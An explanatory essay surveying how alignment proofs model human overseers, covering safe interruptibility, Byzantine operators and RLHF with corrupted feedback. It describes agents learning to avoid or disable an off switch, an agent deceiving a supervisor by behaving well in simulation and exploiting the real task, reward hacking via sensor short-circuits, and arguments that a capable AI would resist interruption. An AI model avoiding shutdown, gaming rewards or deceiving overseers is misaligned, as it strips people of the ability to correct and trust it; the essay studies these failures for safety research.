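# Adversarial, noisy or cooperative: how alignment proofs model the human overseer

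## What must a proof about AI assume about the people overseeing it?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Most methods in use depend on people who oversee a system by comparing its answers, demonstrating tasks, rejecting some of its actions or occasionally switching it off. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgement at every stage, from the choice of training data to live supervision, and complain that its cognitive and social properties "remain strikingly under-examined". According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), errors that people make under time pressure end up trained into the system.

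Besides these practical methods, there is a smaller body of mathematical work in which researchers try to prove that a supervised system will behave well. To do so, they have to specify what the supervisor does. Here, an *overseer* is a person who stops, rates, instructs or judges an AI system, and an *overseer model* is a proof's assumption about how that person behaves.

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the system takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns those numbers, so it is the formal stand-in for what the designers want. A *policy* is the rule behind the system's actions: given everything that has happened so far, it fixes how likely each action is. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, write the goal of such a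 system at time $t$ as finding the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. There is no person in this formula. People come in when they supply the rewards, or when they step in and override the actions, and from then on what the system learns depends partly on them.

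A *guarantee* is a proof about the result. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes one form, a proof that the system will always meet some specification, relative to a model of how the world works. The people overseeing an AI are part of its world, so the model has to include them, and the guarantee is conditional on the overseer behaving as the model assumes. If the real overseer behaves differently, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. This mismatch between the model and the real overseer is usually called *misspecification*.

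The main alignment theorem in *The Oversight Game* (2025) rests on two assumptions about the game between an AI and the person supervising it. One way to satisfy both is to give the AI and the human the same reward function. Any policy change that is better for the AI is then better for the human too, by definition. The argument is valid, but most of the conclusion is already in the premise, so anyone who wants to know whether it applies to a real team of supervisors has to examine the premise.

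### The ways an overseer acts on an AI

An *oversight channel* is a way for a person to affect an AI system, and four are common. The overseer can stop the system, rate what it does (for instance by picking the better of two answers), or demonstrate a task and let the system infer the goal. The overseer can also judge arguments, as in debate, where AI systems argue over a question and a person decides which was right. Judging arguments is meant for work that people cannot easily check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model writing code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

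*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and switching the robot off as the same kind of event, a human's choice from a set of options. Someone who switches a robot off preferred that to doing nothing, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was bad.

A proof can assume different things about the same overseer for each channel they use, such as a stop button or a reward function, so each channel's assumptions need to be examined separately. Orseau and Armstrong study safe interruptibility, the property that a learning system does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions. They let the operator interrupt in any pattern, but they assume that the operator "has designed a correct reward function".

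### Four models of the overseer

The *arbitrary overseer* may do anything, so a theorem about this overseer must hold for every possible behaviour, including the worst. A cash machine customer is an everyday example. The bank's accounts must be correct whatever buttons the customer presses, in whatever order, and whether the customer is careful, careless or dishonest.

A *strategic overseer* has their own goals and misreports to steer the AI towards them. Similarly, a diner who thinks a restaurant deserves three stars might give it one, because its average is four and a one-star rating will lower it more. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to shift the final policy in their own favour. It distinguishes this problem from adversarial corruption, where someone tampers with a fraction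 of the data. A strategic rater lies only when there is something to gain, so one can design rules that make honesty the rater's best choice. Incentives don't help when data is corrupted arbitrarily, so the algorithm itself has to be robust to the corruption.

The *Boltzmann-rational overseer* means well and makes mistakes, with small mistakes much more common than large ones. A shopper choosing between two nearly identical jars of jam will often take the slightly worse one, and will hardly ever take the one with mould in it. Jeon and colleagues give the standard formula. If the option $c$ has reward $r(c)$, the overseer picks it with probability

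$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))} ,$$

where the sum runs over all the options and $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is blind chance, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person never errs. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the overseer picks the better one 73% of the time when it leads by one unit of reward, and 95% of the time when it leads by three. The formula has a long history in psychology and economics. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from a picture of somebody who settles for a choice that is good enough on average, and who is otherwise as unpredictable as that allows.

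A *cooperative overseer* shares the AI's payoff and acts to help the AI increase it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game, later called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. The human therefore has a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, making a cup of coffee efficiently while the robot watches would teach it less than explaining the steps and showing it where the spare coffee is.

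These four assumptions can't be ranked from worst to best because they describe different things about the overseer. Cooperation concerns what the overseer wants, and Boltzmann rationality concerns how accurately the overseer acts on it, so a cooperative overseer can still make mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) separates the two in a model of an AI that can ask a human for instructions. An aligned human picks the move with the highest payoff for the AI, a misaligned human picks the move with the lowest, and an irrational human picks between the moves at random. A theorist who allows an arbitrary overseer assumes nothing about motive or accuracy, so the other three assumptions are special cases of this one.

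### Random and systematic error

A *random error* varies from one attempt to the next, while a *systematic error* recurs every time the same kind of question is asked. A tired proofreader who skips a line is making a random error, and a second reading will probably catch it. A proofreader who believes that "accomodate" is the correct spelling is making a systematic error, and will miss it on every reading.

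Asking an overseer the same question repeatedly helps correct random errors but can make systematic ones worse. If an overseer gets a question right 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority of eleven answers is right about 92% of the time. But if the question is of a type that misleads the overseer, who gets it wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong about 92% of the time. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the same pattern in scientific datasets, where correct values outvote random errors but a systematic error can become the majority, at which point no purely statistical method can tell it from the truth.

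Work on debate formalizes this distinction. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK institute, treats the person as a *human oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer drawn from a probability distribution. A procedure that consults the oracle can reduce the effect of noise by sampling more answers. If the oracle is systematically wrong, the procedure needs different questions.

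The Boltzmann formula allows only for random error. For any $\beta$ above zero, the best option is always the most likely choice, so enough repetitions will reveal it. This is a strong assumption about people, which the word "noisy" can hide. The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) mentions implicit biases that come from annotators' cultural backgrounds and biases that annotators introduce on purpose. More ratings from the same people would not average out either kind of bias.

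### Three meanings of "adversarial"

People who write about oversight use "adversarial" for at least three different things.

Calling the overseer "adversarial" can mean that a theorem holds however the human behaves. A convenient way to prove such a result is to imagine an opponent who always picks the worst behaviour. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, calls the equivalent assumption in computer science the "Murphy's Law" model of data, and considers it rather paranoid outside security. The proof doesn't assume that the human is actually hostile, just as a proof that a sorting routine is fast on every list doesn't assume that someone chose the list to slow it down.

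"Adversary" can also mean a person who is trying to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, uses "the user is an adversary" to describe misuse, where somebody directs an AI to cause damage that its developer did not want.

"Adversarial" can also describe the AI. Shah and colleagues attribute misalignment to the fact that "the AI is an adversary", as when a system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it has the information to know they are false. Even an honest and careful overseer can fail here, because the questions are no longer a fair sample. Someone who errs on one ordinary question in a thousand can err on nearly every question they receive if the AI's behaviour concentrates the questions in that thousandth, and the UK institute's post warns that trained debaters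 might do this. It can happen without the AI planning it, because training on human approval rewards whatever "looks good", including some things that are bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts more undetected systematic errors from AI systems than from human researchers, because so much alignment research is hard to check.

A theorem can cover every human behaviour without assuming that the human is hostile. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Adam and Bob ride in two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. Here Adam is only nervous, but he could instead be malicious and brake in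 a pattern meant to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. The interruptions and their effects are analogous in the two cases, so El Mhamdi and colleagues can offer the same solution for both. They describe it as resilience to *Byzantine* operators, a term from computing for participants whose behaviour may be arbitrarily bad. A proof that covers the malicious Adam therefore also covers the nervous one.

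A hostile or selfish human doesn't always require a worst-case theorem either. The diner with the one-star review acts against the other diners, but predictably, and a proof can rely on that predictability.

### What a weaker assumption costs

A theorem about an arbitrary overseer applies to everyone, but a theorist may still have reason to assume more, because a guarantee is only as good as the outcome with the worst overseer it covers. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of overseers that the assumption allows. The performance one can guarantee is the minimum over $\mathcal{H}$, and adding overseers to the set can lower that minimum or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. A weaker assumption therefore makes the theorem apply to more people but usually weakens its conclusion.

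Computer scientists have faced this tradeoff for decades. Roughgarden observes that a good worst-case guarantee spares the user from having to know which inputs matter. But worst-case analysis is pessimistic. The simplex method, a standard way of solving allocation problems, takes exponential time on certain contrived inputs but is fast on almost all the inputs people give it. One can prove more by assuming nicer inputs, but the resulting algorithms "only work if we know those conditions hold", as *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) puts it.

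Learning theory quantifies the trade-off in a setting close to human rating, where a learner tries to recover a rule from examples with yes-or-no labels, some of them wrong. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys results showing that if each label flips at random with probability $\eta$, learning can succeed at any $\eta$ below one half, though it takes more work as $\eta$ approaches one half. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that this is possible because random flips preserve the ranking of the candidate rules. A rule that is wrong on a fraction $e$ of cases disagrees with a fraction $\eta + (1 - 2\eta)e$ of the noisy labels. With 30% of labels flipped, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them and a rule with 10% true error disagrees with 34%, so the perfect rule still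 fits the labels better.

If an adversary instead chooses the bad examples, both the cases and their labels, the tolerable rate of bad examples falls to roughly the error rate one is prepared to accept. If two candidate rules differ on only 2% of cases, an adversary who controls just under 2% of the examples can draw them all from those cases and label them to fit the false rule, so that each label appears there equally often. The data then look the same whichever rule is true. Any rule the learner chooses will be wrong on at least 1% of cases under one of the two candidates, and more data or faster computers will not help.

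Adversarial errors do not always make learning harder than random ones. Diochnos shows that if the adversary can corrupt only labels, and has an independent chance below one half of doing so on each example, learning needs no more data than it does under random flips. Correct labels then remain in the majority for every kind of case. The damage described above came from the adversary's freedom to choose which cases to lie about. Systematic human error is similar because it concentrates on particular questions, though without ill will.

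The UK institute's post has a sensible standard for choosing an overseer model: the assumption should be plausible in advance, testable by experiment and useful for proving things. These criteria conflict. The arbitrary overseer needs no testing, but it can leave a theorist with little to prove. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational or cooperative overseer lets the theorist prove far more, but an experiment on real people can show that the assumption is false.

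## Does safe interruptibility treat the overseer as an adversary?

When Orseau and Armstrong published their work on safe interruptibility in 2016, newspapers wrote about Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi and colleagues call this misleading, because installing a kill switch is easy. The hard part is training an agent (a system that learns by acting) that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

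Orseau and Armstrong's theorems hold for any pattern of button presses, so people sometimes describe the overseer as an adversary. That description is fair for the presses, but the proofs otherwise assume a trustworthy and very competent overseer.

### The robot in the rain

Orseau and Armstrong begin with a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which matters more and has a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so sorting looks better. The human only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the robot learns to stay indoors because the shutdowns in its data look like part of being outdoors.

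Their remedy starts with how the interruption works. The button leaves the robot's observations alone and temporarily replaces its policy, so that the robot seems to have stopped of its own accord. An *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- The *initiation function* $I$ takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the agent should stop. A signal from a remote control can trigger it, and so can a detector that finds the robot at the edge of a cliff.
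- The *interruption policy* $\pi^{INT}$ fixes what the agent does during an interruption, such as standing still or backing away.
- The bound $\theta_t$ limits the probability that an interruption takes effect at time $t$.

Together they turn the agent's own policy $\pi$, the *base policy*, into a mixture. After history $h$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

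If someone has pressed the button ($I = 1$) and $\theta_t = 0.9$, the agent obeys nine times in ten and otherwise acts as it would have if no one had pressed it.

### The definition

Roughly, a safely interruptible agent should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Let $h_t$ be the history up to time $t$, including all the interruptions, and let $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from there on if the interruptions stop for good. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the task without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong call $\pi$ safely interruptible if, for *any* initiation function and *any* interruption policy, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

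$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \big[ V^{\pi^*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \big] = 0$$

with probability 1. In a weaker version, only the average of this gap over time has to vanish.

Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calls this sort of behaviour "effective disbelief". Suppose a gambler's wins and losses count for nothing whenever a coin lands heads. Whatever she believes about the coin, she will bet any sum on tails at any odds, just like someone who thinks heads is impossible. Similarly, a safely interruptible agent has to act as though the button will stay untouched, but it need not believe this.

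### An agent that plans around the button

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state world to show that an agent fails the definition of safe interruptibility if it takes the interruptions into account and collects as much reward as it can in spite of them.

In state 1, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action $b$ gives 0.9 and leads back to state 1. In state 2, action $a$ also gives 1, but the operator can interrupt the agent there and force it to take action $b$ for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, the best policy is to take $a$ every time, which has a value of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$.

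Now suppose that interruptions take effect at least half the time. The policy of always choosing $a$ is then worth at most

$$1 + 0.5\,(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0) + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.75,$$

where the last term generously assumes that there are no more interruptions after the second step. An agent that stays in state 1 and takes $b$ forever gets $0.9 / (1 - 0.5) = 1.8$. The agent that maximizes its real reward therefore never visits state 2. Its policy remains 0.2 short of the optimum however long it runs, so it fails even the weaker version of the definition. More worryingly for the operator, the button only works in state 2, so the agent has in effect disabled it.

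### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that learn by filling in a table. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action just taken towards a target, which is the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$:

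$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next.

When the operator forces action $b$ in state 2, Sarsa uses the value of that forced action to update its estimate for the previous step. If interruptions take effect half the time, Sarsa's value for $a$ in state 1 settles at 1.75 or less and its value for $b$ at 1.8 or more, so it learns to avoid state 2. Q-learning updates its estimate using the value of the best action in state 2, whichever action the operator forces. Its values for state 1 settle at 2 for $a$ and 1.9 for $b$, the same as without interruptions.

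Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps exploring, and that Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, computes the target using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. They prove that this small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

*Off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning learn the value of the best policy while following a different one, whereas *on-policy* algorithms such as Sarsa learn the value of the policy they follow. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* explains the success of off-policy agents with an older idea: an agent won't resist a change if it is given whatever reward it expects to lose. An off-policy agent's estimates are the same whichever policy it follows, so it expects to lose nothing from an interruption and the compensation is zero.

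### Why the button must sometimes fail

The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If the button always worked in some state, the agent would only take the interruption action there and would never learn the value of the other actions. So $\theta_t$ has to start below 1 and rise slowly.

In one schedule that works, the agent explores at random with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$th visit to a state and ignores the button with probability $c'/\sqrt{n}$. It does both at once with probability $cc'/n$. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so the agent never stops exploring. If the chance of ignoring the button shrank like $1/n$ instead, the chance of doing both would shrink like $1/n^{1.5}$. That series has a finite sum, so exploration could end for good with some estimates still wrong.

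With $c' = 1$, the agent ignores one press in ten on its hundredth visit to a state and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. Under another schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, the agent still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. The draws are independent at each step, so an operator who keeps pressing will soon interrupt the agent, but this is still awkward for an emergency button. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such slow schedules are designed for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may do in practice. An engineer who picks a faster schedule for this reason is making an assumption about the operator.

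### Arbitrary with the button, perfect elsewhere

Orseau and Armstrong stress in a remark that $I$ and $\theta$ do not model the probability that a human presses the button. They are part of the agent and describe what it does once somebody has pressed the button. The paper does not model when people press it, so the overseer is fully arbitrary. The operator could ignore the button for a week, or press it whenever the robot does something well, and Q-learning would still converge to the same values.

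The same overseer has to supply a correct reward function. If the reward function is wrong, the theorem only ensures that interruptions won't stop the agent from learning the wrong task. Proofs that tolerate dishonest ratings need different methods. Orseau and Armstrong also don't want the agent to be "interruptible by anyone at any time". They let the designers decide what counts as an interruption and suggest using a digitally signed message, which would prevent strangers from interrupting the agent.

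The guarantee also doesn't cover the harm that an interruption itself can do. A malicious operator could choose an interruption policy that drives the robot into a ditch. The definition compares the agent with an optimal policy that starts from the same history, so both start in the ditch, and the agent meets the definition if it does as well as possible from there. The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa rule out ditches the agent can't escape by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. These assumptions are reasonable for studying how interruptions affect what an agent learns, but protecting against sabotage would require a much stronger guarantee.

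In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) say of earlier work on interruptibility that "None of these frameworks assume adversaries". Yet three of them had written the 2017 paper on malicious operators. The 2018 paper's adversary is a third party who tampers with what the agent perceives, or even with the operator. For example, someone might change the music in a self-driving car so that the passenger feels like going fast and is less inclined to intervene.

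In Åslund and colleagues' formal example, the adversary makes a dangerous state look like a familiar one. The operator can interrupt the agent only in the familiar state. An agent that always takes the action it estimates to be best will keep repeating that action in the dangerous state and get stuck there. They therefore want the agent to keep some randomness in its behaviour forever, giving up some reward for a chance of escape.

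### Byzantine operators and several learners

El Mhamdi and colleagues claim resilience to Byzantine operators, and say safely interruptible agents can learn while someone constantly interrupts them "in the worst possible manner". Their setting is harder than Orseau and Armstrong's because several agents learn at once, as when Bob's car tailgates Adam's.

Bob never touches his controls, so his car has no interruptions of its own to ignore. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm wouldn't help, because Bob's car treats Adam's braking as part of the traffic. Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't apply here either, because it compares the agent with an optimal policy, and the optimal policy for Bob's car depends on what Adam's car is learning.

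El Mhamdi and colleagues replace optimality with a condition on each step of learning, which they call *dynamic safe interruptibility*. It must again hold for any initiation function and any interruption policy. There must be a sequence $\theta$ rising to 1 under which the agents still try everything infinitely often, and each agent $i$ of the $m$ agents must update its table in a way that doesn't depend on $\theta$:

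$$P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t, \theta\big) = P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t\big).$$

Q-learning meets this condition if every agent sees the others' actions and keeps a table over their joint actions, because an interruption changes which joint action occurs but not what that joint action leads to.

Joint tables become enormous, though, so in practice agents often learn only about their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that these *independent learners* fail even in a very simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if they match. The operators' interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. If the second agent currently prefers 1, the first agent gets a reward for playing 0 only when the second makes an uninterrupted exploratory move to 0. This happens with probability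 $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$, where $\epsilon$ is the rate of exploration. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first agent learns that playing 0 earns a reward 10% of the time if there are no interruptions and 1% of the time if $\theta = 0.9$, so what it learns about its own action depends on how often the other agent's operator interrupts.

To repair this, they send every agent a signal after each step indicating whether any agent was interrupted, and each agent discards the steps where one was. Discarding data can also introduce bias. If an agent discarded every step that ended in a certain place, it would have no data about reaching that place. The repair works because, in this model, the chance of an interruption depends on the situation before the step, not on its outcome. An operator who could see the outcome before deciding whether to have the step discarded could still mislead the agents.

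Even the Byzantine operator has to follow some rules. El Mhamdi and colleagues also concede that interruptions can make agents visit some situations more often than others. If the agents could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, this may make one of those patterns more likely. A malicious Adam could perhaps still influence which habits the two cars end up with, but he could no longer create one that would be impossible without interruptions.

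### Which algorithms ignore the overseer?

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory on algorithms that use neural networks instead of tables. The agent has to cross a small grid through a corridor, where half the time an interruption freezes it until the episode ends. It can avoid this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the interruptions. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, did not, as the theory predicts. But Rainbow behaved this way only after the researchers changed their code so that it learned from the action the agent actually took during an interruption. Before that, it learned from the action the agent had proposed, and so attributed the results of one action to another.

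*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that results like these do not generalize to a rule that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy algorithms adapt to them. It studies a broader problem in which the executed action can differ from the chosen one for any reason, including a supervisor's veto, a safety constraint or a damaged motor. A function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ gives the probability that the agent ends up taking action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. This probability can depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's plans for other situations before letting it proceed. Whatever $P_A$ is, Q-learning learns the policy that would be best without modification, provided it tries every action in every state infinitely often.

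The repaired version of Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, also ignores modifications to its actions, although it is on-policy. Whether an algorithm ignores modifications depends on the equation that its estimates satisfy in the long run, and they do not appear in that equation for Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, takes account of future modifications but not of the one that may affect its current action, so it may avoid places where people interrupt it. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and keep those that earn the most reward, take account of all modifications. They can learn to avoid oversight and to look compliant while under it.

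To show the difference, Langlois and Everitt built a test with a deliberately flawed reward function. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and can either complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent receives −3. Langlois and Everitt also adapted two of Leike and colleagues' grids. One has an off switch that the agent can disable, and the other has a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward and then makes the agent move at random.

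| Algorithm | Behaviour in the supervised task | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Picks the real task and exploits openly (−3) | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Picks the real task and exploits openly (−3) | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Picks the simulation and exploits it (1) | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in simulation, then exploits the real task (3) | Yes | No |

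Evolution strategies scored highest by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their very low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. This makes assuming a correct reward function somewhat less worrying, since an agent that ignores oversight doesn't learn to hide its mistakes from the overseer.

### The price of ignoring interruptions

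The same property leads a Q-learning agent to drink the whisky, because it values each action as if it could follow its best policy afterwards and so doesn't account for damage to its own ability to act. Langlois and Everitt say that a designer can sometimes get both behaviours right by treating the effects of whisky as part of the world and the operator's interruptions as changes to the agent's actions. But the designer has to make this distinction in advance.

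Some interruptions are also worth preparing for. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. and that should put down whatever it is carrying first. They think this may need a completely different solution. Even an unexpected interruption can cause problems after it ends. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that rely on a memory of recent traffic. When a pilot or safety system took over, the memory became less informative, and the drone was more likely to collide after it regained control. Designs that fed information about the interruption into the memory helped, and the best of them cut these collisions by 74%. So an agent may need to know about an interruption even if it shouldn't learn to avoid one.

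A deeper objection is that an agent may foresee interruptions. MIRI, in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presented the work as a new approach to *corrigibility*, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility* (2017), replies that the work covers only what an agent learns after an actual interruption. A sufficiently intelligent AI could work out beforehand that it must keep running to achieve its goals, and would have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible.

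Orseau and Armstrong prove that an idealized agent, which no real computer could run, can learn to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment and still be safely interruptible in the weaker sense. But this agent plans as if it won't be interrupted. Yudkowsky has in mind an agent that includes the button in its plans, like the one that refuses to enter state 2. His objection seems right. The theorem shows that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent resist the button, but it doesn't cover an agent that reasons about its own off switch.

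For today's AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" in a more practical sense. Operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls. It advises developers to build the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop. This approach relies on denying the agent access to the mechanism, whereas Orseau and Armstrong try to ensure that the agent never learns to manipulate it.

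An agent that ignores interruptions learns nothing from them, although a person who hits the stop button has often noticed something wrong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies the opposite approach, in which the agent does not know the true reward and learns by trying to avoid being stopped. Avoiding stops is enough to learn the task if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one. But if the supervisor steps in only to prevent one particular disaster, many useless policies also avoid being stopped. In the paper's example, a supervisor stops a spacecraft that descends too fast near the ground, and an existing algorithm learns never to approach the ground. The paper's method does better by staying close to an earlier policy that already encodes some information about the task.

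Learning from the button therefore requires an assumption about why people press it. The off-switch game, in which a robot considers what a human's decision to switch it off reveals, makes such an assumption explicit. A spiteful supervisor who stopped the spacecraft whenever it neared the landing pad could teach a learner like the one Pronovost and colleagues describe to hover forever. Q-learning with a correct reward function would still learn to land.

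## What can be proved when some human feedback is dishonest?

A safely interruptible agent can tolerate a malicious operator because its rewards are correct whatever the operator does. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the rewards come from the overseers. They compare pairs of answers or attempts at a task, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. The system then learns a policy that scores well on this function, so an overseer who lies can change the system's goal.

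Researchers have proved several guarantees that allow for lying raters, but all of them assume the lies are limited in some way. An impossibility result from 2017 shows that some such restriction is necessary.

### Lies without limit

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent whose observed reward can differ from its true reward. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The model also covers software bugs and deceived supervisors.

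An agent's *regret* is the difference between what the best policy earns and what the agent earns. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the observed reward can differ from the true one in any way, and both lie between 0 and 1, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, where it could be baking cakes. Either these readings are right, or they are exactly reversed and it should be baking. The robot observes the same thing in both cases, so it behaves the same way, and over 100 steps its true rewards in the two cases must add up to 100. In at least one of them it earns 50 or less, while the best policy earns 100. The robot could do as well in the worst case as any learning algorithm by tossing a coin once and staying in whichever room it picked.

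Limiting the number of false readings may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues construct a world where at most two states have false readings, the agent can go anywhere, and most states have fairly good rewards. With ten states that might be corrupt, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose 0.9 per step out of a possible 1, and so can a more careful agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. This happens when the state the agent ends up preferring is really the worst and the one with the lowest reading is the best. The agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, so no other observation contradicts the false reading.

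An agent can identify a state's true reward despite some false reports if it can learn about that reward from enough places. If at most $q$ places give false reports and the agent can ask more than $2q$, the majority must be right. A single place that the designers know to be safe is also enough. But Everitt and colleagues say that this assumption suits faulty sensors better than mistaken people. A broken sensor distorts whatever the agent observes from one place, whereas a person who is wrong about a state's reward may repeat the mistake wherever the agent asks.

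### Limits on the number of lies

Work on RLHF uses two standard limits on how much feedback an attacker can corrupt. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) assumes that all the comparisons are collected before training and that an attacker can alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, changing either which attempt won or the record of the attempts. The second limit applies when comparisons arrive one at a time while the system learns, and it allows an adversary to flip at most $C$ labels over $K$ rounds. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) lets this adversary see the pair of options and the honest answer before deciding whether to flip it.

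Both adversaries can save their lies for the comparisons where they do the most damage.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove one of the clearest guarantees of the second kind. In each round the system attempts a task, and a person says whether the attempt was better than a fixed reference attempt. Ni and Lai care about bad outcomes in particular, so they judge a policy by its average reward in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average. When the system already knows how its actions affect the world, its total regret over $K$ rounds is, with high probability, at most of order

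$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} \;+\; \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

The first term is the regret that comes from learning from honest but noisy people. It grows with $d$, the number of features the reward depends on, because there is more to learn. It shrinks as $\kappa$ grows, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the raters' choices respond to a difference in reward. If raters choose almost at random between a good attempt and a slightly worse one, $\kappa$ is small and each label contains little information. The term grows only as the square root of $K$, so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

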